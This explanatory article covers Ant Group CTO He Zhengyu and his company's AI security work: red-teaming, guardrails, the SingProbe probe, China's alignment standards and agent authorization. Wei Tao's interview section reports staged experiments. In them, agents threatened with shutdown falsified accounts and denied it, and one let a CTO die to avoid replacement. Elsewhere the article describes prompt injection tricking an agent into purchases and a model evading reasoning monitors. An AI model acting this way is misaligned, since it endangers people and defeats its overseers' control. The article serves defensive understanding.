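# He Zhengyu on using AI to secure AI and controlling the risks of large models

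## Who He Zhengyu is and what he has said about model risk

He Zhengyu (何征宇) is the chief technology officer of Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company behind the payment service Alipay. He is the family name, and some English sources write Zhengyu He. He runs the computing systems that Ant's payments depend on and leads the team that builds the company's large models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of data, such as the language models behind chatbots. Three views on the security of such models are attributed to him. They are that companies should use AI to secure AI, that developers should attack their models in testing and align them with regulation and ethics, and that security has to be built in alongside capability from the start. Ant has put versions of these ideas into its products and publicity. It is harder to establish how far He himself has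 argued for them in public, because the statements that can be traced to him are few, short and mostly about other things.

### From infrastructure to large models

*AI isn't the rival, the person who masters it is*, a November 2025 profile in The Straits Times, gives the fullest account of He Zhengyu's early life. He was born in Hunan to an accountant and a mathematics teacher, entered a fast-track programme for gifted students, and at 15 was studying engineering at the Beijing Institute of Technology. He stayed for a master's degree and later earned a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He joined Ant in 2018 and became chief technology officer in 2023.

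His main field is infrastructure. The World Economic Forum's *He Zhengyu*, an undated biography, describes his current work as a "financial-grade cloud-native computing platform", meaning software that runs across many interchangeable servers with as little interruption as a bank or payment network requires. Under him this infrastructure has reached its fifth generation and serves about 1.3 billion users of Ant and its partners.

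Large models are the newer part of He's job. In October 2025 Ant Group (2025) released Ling-1T, an open-source language model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). An account of the launch on the Chinese portal 网易 (NetEase) names He as the leader of the Ling team. It also describes the team's effort to switch freely between different kinds of chip, so that Ant can work without the scarcest and most expensive ones. When He talks about safety, he speaks as the executive who builds and releases the models, and so has an interest in their reputation. Ant has other senior people whose jobs include speaking on AI security, among them its chief scientist Wang Weiqiang and its chief technology security officer Wei Tao, and much of what sounds like He's position is theirs.

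He very probably still holds the post in December 2026, though no announcement from that month confirms it. The World Economic Forum's page, which carries a 2026 copyright line, lists him as chief technology officer. According to a Hangzhou news report of 10 October, *吴敏芝出任新支付宝事业群总裁兼任蚂蚁CPO，蚂蚁加速押注智能体商业* (郑, 2026), Ant's chief executive Han Xinyi announced on 21 September that Alipay's main business group would merge with the digital payments group and the credit-scoring unit Zhima Credit, under Wu Minzhi. The report also covers changes among the engineers, including a new job title for former front-end engineers, but mentions no change of chief technology officer.

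### Why a payments company worries about wrong answers

A large model can hallucinate, or make up a statement and present it as fact. When a chatbot does this, the user may or may not act on the false statement. An agent is an AI system that also takes actions, such as calling services or making payments. If it hallucinates a price, a refund policy or a payee, the mistake can become a transaction before anyone checks it, and the customer, the merchant or the payment company bears the loss.

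Manipulation is the more serious case. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a message, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. A fraudster can now try to manipulate an account holder's agent instead of deceiving the account holder. Ant Group (2026) named prompt injection as a threat in July 2026, when its AI Security Lab released SingGuard-NSFA, a guardrail for agents. A guardrail screens what goes into or comes out of a model and can block, stop or replace an answer.

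Small error rates matter at Ant's scale. Alipay has processed 300 million AI payments, Zheng reported, so a fault in one payment per million would mean 300 faulty payments. Its assistant A Bao (阿宝) converted more than ten thousand services for use by AI in its first three months. Ant's health application A Fu (阿福) has 150 million users and answers nearly 20 million consultations in a day, and a wrong answer there threatens someone's health. Han wants every Alipay user to have an AI wallet, though he conceded in September that this kind of commerce was arriving "much more slowly than everyone expected". He attributed the delay to merchants waiting for users and users waiting for decent services.

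### The dated record

He Zhengyu's earliest traceable remarks on AI security come from a speech at the Fortune Innovation Forum in Hong Kong on 27 March 2024. *Breaking the AI Accessibility Barrier* (PG, 2024), an article on the small technology blog TechRounder, covered the speech two days later. The speech was about access to AI. He told the audience that AI "should be for everyone" and presented Bailing, Ant's foundation model (a large model on which many products are built), which the Chinese government had cleared for public release in November 2023. Over the 2024 Chinese New Year, Ant had used Bailing to let Alipay users appear as characters in classic films, and the feature drew more than 600 million visits in 12 days.

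Security came up as a condition of that expansion. He said that Ant had started in payments and that "we deal with people's money, so safety and security are in our DNA." He explained that Ant tests all its AI products rigorously on its own platform, Yitianjian, and also puts them through a technology ethics review. PG paraphrased his explanation of the testing, so his exact words are unknown.

The PG article is a weak source to rely on so heavily. Its references include an Ant press release, so it may draw partly on the company's own account, and no transcript of the speech has been found. *Fortune Innovation Forum kicks off in Hong Kong* (Royle and Brady, 2024), Fortune's newsletter from that day, confirms the event and reports that speakers had discussed AI at length, but it does not mention He. Still, the remarks are unsurprising from a payments executive, and there is little reason to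 doubt that he made them.

He also talked in Hong Kong about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could learn and reason across fields as a person does. He compared the AI of early 2024 to a teenager, able to do remarkable things but still dependent on what people already knew. He said the road to AGI was "a marathon, not a 100-meter dash", and he looked forward to systems that would produce new knowledge by themselves.

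By November 2025 his tone had become more urgent. The Straits Times reported a speech to about 300 people at a Singapore National Employers Federation summit, in which He told employers not to see AI "as an opponent that will replace you". They risked losing instead to "the people who actually master AI", he said, just as people who refused to use Google in its early days had fallen behind. In an interview with the newspaper, he admitted that Ant had misjudged generative AI. The company had worked with foundation models before ChatGPT became well known, "but we never thought it would become such a huge thing." His team would now "focus 200 per cent on AI", and on AGI in particular. In line with that focus, Ant's technology spending rose 49 per cent in 2025 to 35.03 billion yuan, the most in its history, by Zheng's account.

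According to the World Economic Forum's biography, He "strongly believes" that security and reliability have to be the core of technical infrastructure for financial institutions, so that business continues without interruption. This is a view about servers, networks and databases, so it is limited evidence of what he thinks about model risk. A payment system can keep out every intruder and never go down while a model running on it confidently gives a customer false information, because hallucination is a fault in what the model has learned, not in the infrastructure. His belief in secure infrastructure may well extend to models, but the biography does not mention them.

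### How well the record supports the three views

The view with the weakest link to He is AI against AI, the use of AI systems to find, block or detect the harms that other AI systems cause or make possible. No traceable statement of his contains the phrase or its Chinese equivalent, 以AI对抗AI. The closest he comes is mentioning Yitianjian, which PG calls an "AI security detection platform", but he names the product without stating the principle behind it. PG's description could mean a platform that uses AI or one that only inspects it. Ant's own material does suggest heavy automation. The technology site BestHub, summarizing a post by Ant's engineers, describes a testing platform called Yijian 2.0 that generates tens of thousands of test samples a day.

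The slogan appears in publicity for a contest that Ant co-hosted with the China Society of Image and Graphics and the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance. Business Wire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2025 Launched to Fight Bad AI* (2025) announced the contest, which covered security techniques for images, video and audio and offered more than $120,000 in prizes. In the full headline, the aim is to fight bad AI "with Good AI". The wording is the organisers', and it shows that the idea is in circulation at Ant. It is unknown whether the chief technology officer coined the slogan or has ever used it in a talk.

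The support for attack testing and alignment is better, though partial. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking one's own system to find its failures before others do. He said that Ant tests its AI products rigorously, which could include red-teaming but could also mean only checking that a product handles ordinary requests correctly. Output alignment means training or steering a model so that its answers conform to stated legal, regulatory and ethical norms. He also described an ethics review, but PG presents this as the human side of Ant's process, in which people judge a product rather than change how the model answers. He's reported remarks on security do not mention regulation. PG mentions the government's approval of Bailing as background.

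At Ant, it is the specialists who have discussed these methods in detail. Wang Weiqiang gave the keynote on the subject at the World AI Conference in July 2024, according to BestHub's *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference*. Wang called for more security, reliability and controllability within the existing framework for governing trustworthy AI. The white paper presented there called for government regulation, corporate self-discipline, testing, trained staff and a supporting industry. The summary of the engineers' post is more technical and lists training on human and AI feedback as ways to align a model with human values. He Zhengyu may agree with all of this, and as head of the Ling team he would have some part in carrying it out, but these statements come from Wang and the engineers.

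Built-in security, the idea of designing protection into a model and its surroundings from the start, comes closest to something He has actually said. With "in our DNA", he claims that security was there at the company's beginning and shapes what it makes. The World Economic Forum's phrase about the "core" of infrastructure suggests something similar. Both phrases express an attitude but offer no guidance on how an engineer should choose training data or decide which tools an agent may use. A company could sincerely hold that attitude and still add all its model safeguards at the end.

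On the available evidence, He Zhengyu has publicly endorsed testing and ethics review for Ant's AI products and has described security as part of the company's character, but the sharper statements about model risk come from other people. Ant presents its security work at Chinese events such as the World AI Conference and the Inclusion Conference on the Bund in Shanghai. He may have made remarks there in Chinese that were not widely reported, and a transcript could change this assessment.

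### The risks he names

When He talks about security, the stakes he mentions are money and the safety of the people who use Ant's products. He told employers that they risk falling behind competitors who use AI better. His admission about generative AI implies another risk, that a company can see a technology early and still misjudge its size. He does not mention hallucination, prompt injection, forged video or the loss of human control over AI in his traceable remarks.

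His colleague Wei Tao discussed control at length in a 2026 interview with 数据猿, *专访蚂蚁集团韦韬*. Wei listed three kinds of loss of control, starting with people's loss of control over AI. He cited coding tools that had wiped out a user's emails or a database, then described two experiments. In the first, researchers told agents that their company was in trouble and that they would be shut down if it failed. Every leading agent began to falsify the accounts and denied it when asked. In the second, an agent chose to let a chief technology officer die in an overheating server room because he or she was about to replace the system. Both scenarios were staged, so they show what agents can do under pressure but not how often they would do it in ordinary use. Wei still takes them seriously, and he also points to structural weaknesses in the agents, such as their lack of an overall view of a task.

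He Zhengyu and Wei have both compared AI to a teenager. He Zhengyu did so in 2024 because AI still depended on what others already knew. Wei, speaking after two more years of AI development, described an adolescent that is "extremely immature" and "very easily manipulated", and is growing up so fast that a month of progress now feels like a year of it did before. The two men also have different jobs. He Zhengyu was speaking to a business forum about access to AI, and later to an audience of employers about competition. Neither topic called for a view on losing control of AI, so his silence on the subject is not evidence that he dismisses it.

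## Using AI to test, guard and detect AI

"AI against AI" can mean three jobs. One model can attack another in testing, so that developers find its failures before customers do. One model can screen another's answers while people use it. A model can also look for fraud that uses AI, such as deepfakes, which are forged images, videos or voices of people.

Of the three uses, He Zhengyu's own words support only testing, and only in part, because he did not make clear whether AI carries out the attacks in Yitianjian's tests. A BestHub summary of Ant's 2024 white paper describes "Ant Tianjian", almost certainly the same platform with "yi" (蚁, "ant") translated. It both assesses and defends large models, and more than 20 outside institutions had adopted it by July 2024. Yitianjian therefore probably does some screening as well as testing.

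### Attacking a model to test it

Automated red-teaming is a loop that starts with developers listing the harms they worry about, since a test rarely finds a failure that nobody thought to look for. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Red Teaming*, the documentation for a commercial testing service, names prompt injection and data leakage among the risks to check for before models and agents go into production. A payments company would add its own risks, such as a false promise of a refund.

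A generator model then writes test prompts for each harm, varying the wording, language and context much faster than people could. A good set also contains harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ant's AI Security Lab produced such pairs to train SingProbe, its runtime probe. A model the lab had prepared for attacks wrote the harmful prompts. An aligned model wrote harmless ones on the same topics with much the same vocabulary, so a detector trained on the pairs cannot succeed just by reacting to alarming words.

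Next, the developers run the prompts on the target model. This may produce tens of thousands of answers, so another model acts as judge and scores each one against written criteria. The judge makes mistakes too, so people check a sample. Suppose the judge passes 10,000 answers as safe, and people read 200 of them at random and find nothing wrong. They can then be about 95 per cent confident that the judge's error rate on those answers is below 1.5 per cent, which means that almost 150 of the 10,000 could still be harmful.

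Finally, the developers retrain the model on its failures and test it again with both old and new prompts. The old prompts show whether the repair worked. The new ones are needed because a model can learn to refuse the old prompts without becoming safer in general. The developers also repeat the harmless prompts, because retraining can make a model refuse ordinary requests.

### Screening answers from outside and from inside

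Red-teaming never finds everything, so companies also screen models in use. An external guardrail, such as Ant Group's SingGuard-NSFA, is a separate model that reads the user's request, the answer or both. According to its model card, *SingGuard NSFA 2B GGUF*, SingGuard-NSFA works in 133 languages, sorts dangerous requests into 24 risks with 160 variants, and checks both requests and responses before an agent acts. It examines one exchange at a time, so it may miss an attack spread over several messages.

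An external guardrail needs no access to the inside of the model it protects, so a company can put the same one in front of almost any model, including one it rents. However, it adds computing and delay. 财经网's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全护栏SingProbe，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026) explains that a guardrail that waits for the complete answer may raise the alarm too late, while one that checks more often needs more computing.

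A runtime probe avoids most of that overhead. As a model generates text, it produces hidden states for each token (a word or piece of a word), which are long lists of numbers that carry information from one layer of the network to the next. The probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers, so no second model has to read the text. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), an external guardrail adds its running time to the model's, whereas a probe runs alongside the model, so the total time is max(T_llm, T_probe), the longer of the two. The probe in that study had 12.6 million parameters and the model 8 billion. The probe finished in under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

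The same study argues that probes are harder to attack because someone who can only send messages and read replies cannot see the hidden states. This holds for a model on a company's own servers, but the argument is weaker for SingProbe as released. Ant published the probes, and anyone can download the models they fit, so attackers could practise against both on their own computers. A company with much to lose would do better to train a private version.

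### SingProbe

The lab released SingProbe on 16 September 2026. It reads hidden states from three layers of the model, one shallow, one in the middle and one deep, and updates its scores with every token:

- **Query intent:** whether the user seems to want something harmful, with a score for each of seven kinds of risk and one for "safe".
- **Response safety:** how dangerous the answer is so far.
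- **Hallucination:** how likely it is that the answer contains made-up statements.

An application can respond by showing a warning, stopping the answer or generating a new one, the technology outlet 智东西 reported in *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026).

Training such a probe is awkward because most safety data have one label for the whole answer, and a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. A probe that learned to treat every word as harmful would raise false alarms at innocent openings. Cui and colleagues therefore weight each token in proportion to exp(βp/T), where p is the probe's current estimate of the risk at that token, T is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. Early in training the estimates are similar, so β stays near 0 and all tokens count about equally. As the estimates spread out, β rises and tokens with higher estimated risk count for more. This concentrates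 training on the harmful part of a harmful answer and on the probe's false alarms in a harmless one.

The lab has fitted SingProbe to 29 open models with 0.6 billion to 753 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and GLM families, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and Ant's own Ling. Each probe works only with the model it was fitted to. He Zhengyu is not one of the report's 15 authors, though its four supervisors include a Weiqiang Wang, presumably Ant's chief scientist.

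The probe adds little delay. On Ling-3.0-flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, it increased the time between tokens by 0.18 per cent when the system handled one request at a time and by 0.45 per cent when it handled 32 at once. 智东西 says the figure of under 0.5 per cent comes from a production environment, but Cui and colleagues describe a controlled load test. If the probe also reads the user's prompt, the first token arrives roughly 1 to 2 per cent later.

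The table compares SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash with the strongest baseline in each of the lab's tests. F1 combines the share of harmful cases that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. AUC is the probability that a harmful or false item scores higher than a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Measure | SingProbe | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
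| Harmful requests | F1 | 0.867 | 0.871 (YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B) |
| Harmful answers | F1 | 0.873 | 0.860 (Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict) |
| Locating harm within an answer | AUC | 0.948 | 0.899 (Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, strict) |
| Hallucination in prepared answers | AUC | 0.801 | 0.800 (DRIFT) |
| Hallucination in the model's own answers | AUC | 0.727 | 0.655 (DRIFT) |

SingProbe is best on harmful answers and third on harmful requests, where GPT-5.1 is also slightly ahead. The lab rebuilt rival probe methods from Anthropic and Alibaba on the same model and data, but the table leaves them out. Anthropic's method reached 0.865 on harmful answers and matched SingProbe almost exactly in locating harm, so Ant's training recipe adds little to what was already known. The free software for so many models is the more useful contribution.

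Detection is still weakest for hallucination. An AUC of 0.73 means that the probe ranks a false answer below a correct one more than a quarter of the time, and on one set of difficult reasoning tasks its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance. Detection works better for harm, even before any appears. Cui and colleagues took answers that were still harmless, recorded the response-safety score, and had the model continue each one eight times. About 2 per cent of the continuations turned unsafe for the answers with the lowest scores, compared with 43 per cent for those with the highest. An operator could use the score to stop an answer before it becomes harmful.

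The lab also built a medical version, SingProbe-Med, which steers an answer away from typical medical errors when the risk rises. 智东西 reported that it corrected 25.03 per cent of the answers the medical model had got wrong. But Cui and colleagues include in that figure answers that went from wrong to merely uncertain, and only 12.58 per cent went from wrong to safe. The intervention also spoiled 1.84 per cent of the previously safe answers.

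### Misses and false alarms

An operator cannot predict the number of alarms from these scores alone, because harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use than in most test sets. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its guardrail catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The guardrail catches 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 harmless requests, so about 9 per cent of its 10,940 alarms are correct. If the service blocks every flagged request, it blocks more than ten harmless requests for each harmful one.

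A lower rate of false alarms helps a great deal. On five sets of mostly harmless questions, SingProbe wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of Ling-3.0-flash's answers, which in this example would mean about 100 false alarms. But the questions largely covered school mathematics, simple programming and general knowledge, and few of them look dangerous. Questions from a payment service's customers about how a scam works would be a more realistic test.

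The medical results show more clearly how hard the choice can be. SingProbe-Med acted on 52 per cent of harmful cases when the lab set it to allow false interventions in at most 10 per cent of harmless ones. With a limit of 1 per cent, it acted on only 12 per cent of harmful cases, far below the 95 per cent that the imaginary guardrail catches at the same limit.

### Deepfakes and the claim for AI SHIELD

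Fraud detection can have the opposite problem, with more fakes than genuine cases. In August 2025 Tianyi Zhang, who runs risk management and cybersecurity at Ant International, told Fortune that in some markets "more than 70% of new enrollments may be deepfake attempts". *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes* (Lim, 2025) reports that the company had identified more than 150 types of deepfake attack. Ant International became an independent unit of Ant Group with its own board in 2024, so these figures come from Zhang rather than He Zhengyu.

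The 70 per cent figure covers attempts to open accounts in some markets, and Zhang qualified it with "may be". A single gang repeating the same trick thousands of times could raise the share. The figure also doesn't show how many fakes got through, which is the number that matters to customers. If 700,000 of 1,000,000 enrolments were fake, a detector with the same error rates as the imaginary guardrail would be right in more than 99 per cent of its alarms but would still let in 35,000 fake customers.

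A month later Ant International launched AI SHIELD, a set of tools to protect AI services in finance. It evaluates agents before release, monitors them in use, and keeps inspecting and red-teaming them. In the announcement Zhang spoke of "harnessing AI itself to strengthen our risk management capabilities". That statement is closer to the idea of using AI to secure AI than anything traceable to He.

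Ant International's headline claim is that AI SHIELD reduces risk by 90 per cent, but the company gave no baseline, test set or method of measurement. The announcement is also inconsistent about which risk fell. It first refers to the risk of vulnerabilities such as unauthorised access and data leakage, and later to "AI service risks" in general. The figure could mean that the tools blocked 90 per cent of the attacks in a laboratory test, or that incidents among real customers fell by 90 per cent. The laboratory result would be much easier to achieve, because the company chooses the attacks. To support the claim, Ant International would need to publish incident rates with and without AI SHIELD on comparable traffic.

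In March 2025 Ant International (2025) announced that its applications of large models had met a security standard from WDTA, a non-governmental organisation. The standard covers data leaks, model tampering and suppliers that break the rules. This outside certification counts in the company's favour, but it came half a year before AI SHIELD, so it cannot confirm what the product achieves.

### Shared blind spots

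Suppose one guardrail misses 50 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a second is added that also misses 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both miss 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 2.5 requests on average. If they fail on the same requests, all 50 still get through. When two guardrails each miss a share p and their failures have a correlation ρ, both miss a share p² + ρp(1 − p). With a correlation of 0.2, 12 requests get through, and with 0.5 about 26 do. The second guardrail also raises false alarms. If it too flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, independently of the first, false alarms nearly double to about 19,900.

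The main objection to using AI against AI is that the correlation may well be high. Models are trained on much of the same public text, and developers use them to write and label each other's training examples. A probe depends even more closely on the model it monitors. If that model has learned a falsehood so thoroughly that its hidden states show no sign of uncertainty, the probe has little to detect. However, in an earlier abstract of their report, Cui and colleagues point to a "capacity mismatch" between external guardrails and increasingly capable models. A small guardrail may not be capable enough to interpret what a much larger model writes, whereas a probe can use the larger model's hidden states. Their results are consistent with this, since SingProbe detected hallucinations better on Ling-3.0-flash than on the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny. Because a probe has this advantage but is less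 independent than an external guardrail, there is reason to use both.

The tests may not be fully independent either. Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped label SingProbe's training data and mark where harm begins in SingStreamBench, the lab's own test of how promptly a guardrail reacts. On that test SingProbe beat the best Qwen3Guard model by 0.960 to 0.890 in locating harm, but on FineHarm, an older test from another group, the two tied at 0.955. The shared labeller could account for part of the difference. The lab's explanation is that FineHarm's labels are noisy and that SingStreamBench is harder, with long harmless passages before the harm. People also checked all 210 samples in the core version of SingStreamBench, so I doubt that Kimi's role explains the whole lead.

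The objection applies more strongly to the lab's test of harmful answers that Ling generated freely. Nobody had labelled those answers, so Cui and colleagues treated the majority verdict of the other three detectors as correct. If every detector misses the same harm, each is scored as right, and if only one detects it, that detector is scored as wrong.

The standard reply is to use models from different developers, keep people involved and continue testing. This is sound if people check for harmful requests that the guardrails miss. Reviewers who read only the 10,940 alarms in the example will not see any of the 50 misses. If they read 10,000 of the unflagged requests at random, they will find an average of 0.5 misses. Red-teaming is much more efficient because the developers already know which prompts are harmful and can immediately count the ones that both guardrails miss. A company needs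 that count, and average scores do not show it.

The overlap will also change as models change. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A monitor that worked well on one model needs to be tested again on the next.

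## Building rules and security into models and agents

If a user gets past a guardrail, the model's response depends on how its developers trained it. Output alignment therefore works on the model itself. Built-in security also covers the training data, the software around the model and what an agent can do. In his traceable remarks, He Zhengyu does not explain how Ant does either, so the details here come from China's rules, common training methods and his colleagues.

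### From a written rule to an answer

Suppose an Alipay customer asks a chatbot which fund guarantees a return of 8 per cent a year. Article 25 of China's Advertising Law forbids investment advertisements from promising a return or suggesting that the investor cannot lose, with exceptions that the state may allow. Legislators wrote the article for advertisers, and it does not specify how a chatbot should answer, so developers have to turn it into a working rule. One example is that the model must never promise or imply a guaranteed return on a fund, must mention that the customer could lose money, and may point to products with fixed interest, such as bank deposits.

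Annotators then label sample answers. "Fund A guarantees 8 per cent" breaks the rule, and "No fund can promise that" complies. "I can't discuss investments" makes no forbidden promise but doesn't help the customer, so needless refusals need their own label. Answers such as "Fund A has never had a losing year" are harder to label, because they may be true and still suggest that the fund is safe. Someone has to decide whether such answers break the rule, and the model learns that decision even if it differs from what lawmakers intended.

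The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a research institute under China's industry ministry, names three typical training methods in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a question x with an approved answer y and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The approved answer becomes more likely, and so do similar answers to similar questions. But the model sees only good examples, so it gets little help in telling a good answer from a bad one that resembles it.

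Direct preference optimisation supplies the comparison. Each question comes with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and the loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from π₀. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability rises more, relative to its starting value, than the rejected answer's. Developers can pair "No fund can promise that" with the line about losing years, which teaches the model not to imply safety, and with the flat refusal, which teaches it that declining to answer is also a poor response.

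In group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to one question and a second model scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 give advantages of about 1.3, 0.6, −1.0 and −1.0. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If the scoring model gives the highest score to a fluent but misleading answer, training will reinforce that answer.

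Finally, the developers test whether the model follows the rule on questions it has not seen. As in red-teaming, they mix disguised requests with legitimate ones. One customer claims that a bank manager has already promised 8 per cent, another wants a poster advertising the fund, and a third asks whether a guaranteed return is a sign of fraud.

### What the Chinese rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in July 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They prohibit content such as incitement to subvert the state and require providers to act against discrimination and improve accuracy. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model (for instance, by further training) and report it. Providers of services that can shape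 public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not specify how often a model may fail.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Ant is one of about 40 organisations that drafted it. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services, which include financial information.

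| What the provider checks | Threshold in GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|
| Source of training data | No use if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Filtered training data | At least 96 per cent acceptable in a manual check of 4,000 items, and 98 per cent in an automated check of a tenth of the data |
| Test questions for generated content | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks |
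| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health |
| Model output | At least 90 per cent of sampled answers free of all 31 risks |

The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's raw output, before a guardrail has removed anything. The test questions also deliberately probe the listed risks, so the mark does not mean that one in ten ordinary answers may be dangerous. The drafters developed the standard from TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, which required a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

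The model should answer the customer's question about 8 per cent, since the standard reserves refusal for obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content. A false promise would probably count as inaccurate content in a financial service. But the standard requires only 20 test questions on each of the two risks in that group, or 40 out of 2,000. A model could fail all 40, answer everything else safely and still score 98 per cent. A separate clause requires financial services to have protection that suits their level of risk, but doesn't set a number. A company that wants to know whether its model gives sound financial answers has to test it on far more than the minimum 40 questions.

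It is also uncertain how strictly the authorities will enforce the standard. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but providers have good reason to follow it because it supports the filing of services. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that its stricter measures are easy to enforce while Chinese developers compete so fiercely. In *Artificial Intelligence in China's Banking Sector*, Lin (2026) describes the country's approach to AI in banking as "develop first", in contrast to the European Union's "regulation first". Lin wants regulators to start with principles, turn them into practical methods through pilots and handbooks, and only then make binding rules.

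### Li Zhenhua's layers

Li Zhenhua, who heads Ant's research institute, has proposed organising such rules in three layers, from value principles through general rules to rules for particular uses, according to 财新网's *蚂蚁集团研究院院长李振华：让AI模型对齐人类价值伦理* (2026). Developers would then test and improve their models on safety, professional quality and humane care. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Li called value orientation, and how to align AI with human values, the fundamental question in AI governance.

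Li's examples came from medicine, but the scheme also suits the fund question. Honesty towards the customer would be a value principle, a ban on misleading claims would be a general rule, and a ban on implying a guaranteed return would be a rule for one use. When the narrow rule does not settle a case, such as the fund with no losing year, annotators can consult the reason behind the rule. The layers are less helpful when principles conflict. Respect for a customer's choices might be a reason to explain a risky fund in full, while concern for the customer's savings might be a reason to discourage the purchase.

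In November 2026, Ant's senior vice-president Zhou Zhifeng described a related scheme for the health assistant A Fu, as 赵 (2026) reported in *蚂蚁集团周志峰：阿福探索“AI回复+医生把关”*. Zhou's scheme has four layers because it adds data and model governance and an organisation to enforce the rules. Value principles, including putting life first and respecting users' autonomy, remain at the top. The committee responsible for GB/T 45654 also moved in this direction in May 2026, when it released ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes the guidelines as a principle-based reference document that stresses human leadership over AI.

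### Security from the data onwards

Rules for answers are one part of built-in security. Sun Bowen, the technical lead of Ant's testing platform Yijian, set out controls for data, training and inference (when a finished model answers users) at the 2023 Pujiang Innovation Forum, the year before He Zhengyu's Hong Kong speech. The source for Sun's talk is AntTech's *Ensuring Trustworthy and Secure AI*, a summary of a company post.

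Developers need to know where their training text came from and remove what could do harm. Researchers at Tsinghua University, Nanyang Technological University and Ant built a tool that finds harmful content through a model's vocabulary. Their study found that 46.6 per cent of the Chinese vocabulary in OpenAI's GPT models was polluted, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. But developers should keep some examples of fraud and label them as such, because a model never trained on a fraudulent promise of 8 per cent will be poor at recognising one.

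GB/T 45654 requires developers to treat the safety of a model's output as one of the main measures of its quality during training. This applies the built-in principle, because a new version that reasons better but gives more dangerous answers should not count as a plain improvement. Developers must also check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and inspect the software they use for training. They must assess the model again after an important update.

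At inference, a model can look up facts that change, such as today's deposit rate, instead of relying on what it learned in training. Guardrails and runtime probes also work at this stage. Ant's financial assistant Zhi Xiaobao (支小宝) has a "safety fence" that classifies a request's topic and the user's intent and mood. Such a fence could classify the fund question as a request for investment advice and apply stricter rules to the answer.

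The academy's report suggests that none of this is unique to Ant, let alone to He Zhengyu. It divides security among development, deployment and use, calls for a "security core" inside the flywheel of AI development, and urges research on "safety by design". Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the Postal Savings Bank of China were among the organisations that helped with the report. Twenty-two companies had signed a set of safety commitments drawn up with the academy's help, and 18 of them had disclosed their practices. The academy also reports that new smart power plants must have AI modules that detect anomalies, verify that nobody has altered the model, and can return to an earlier version.

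The principle is easier to agree on than to carry out. The academy points out that a small safety department struggles to steer a large company, and that a firm using someone else's model cannot inspect its data or parameters and can only add guardrails afterwards. Ant trains its own Ling models, so it could build in safety at every stage of training. If it does, it will have an advantage over a bank that uses another company's model.

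### APASS and the powers of an agent

Sun's three stages fitted models that only answer questions. An agent also needs limits on what it may do, and Ant addressed these with APASS, a trust system for agents that it launched at the Inclusion Conference in Shanghai on 11 September 2026. Chen Liang, the technology chief of Ant's security division, gives the fullest explanation in 财经网's *蚂蚁大安全CTO陈亮：智能体商业规模化落地时，安全需要解决的核心问题是信任* (2026). Chen argues that trust, rather than capability, determines what society dares to give AI. In Chen's view, most of the protection that Alipay developed for ordinary payments still applies, but the customer may be absent when an agent pays, and the agent's authority may be broader than that of a traditional direct debit.

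Imagine a customer who asks an agent to buy a train ticket to Hangzhou for no more than 300 yuan. APASS would have four jobs:

- **Identity:** establish which agent is acting and tie it to the customer it represents.
- **Authorisation:** hold the agent to what the customer has allowed, here one ticket and 300 yuan.
- **Continuing checks of intent:** compare each step with the original request. If a web page tricks the agent into buying a gift card for 280 yuan, the price is within the limit but the purchase is not what the customer wanted.
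- **Records for audit:** preserve evidence of the request, the permission and the payment, so that the parties can later establish who was responsible.

Chen adds that when several agents work together, each must reliably pass identity, intent and authority to the next. Otherwise a travel agent's request for a seat could reach a payment agent without the 300-yuan limit.

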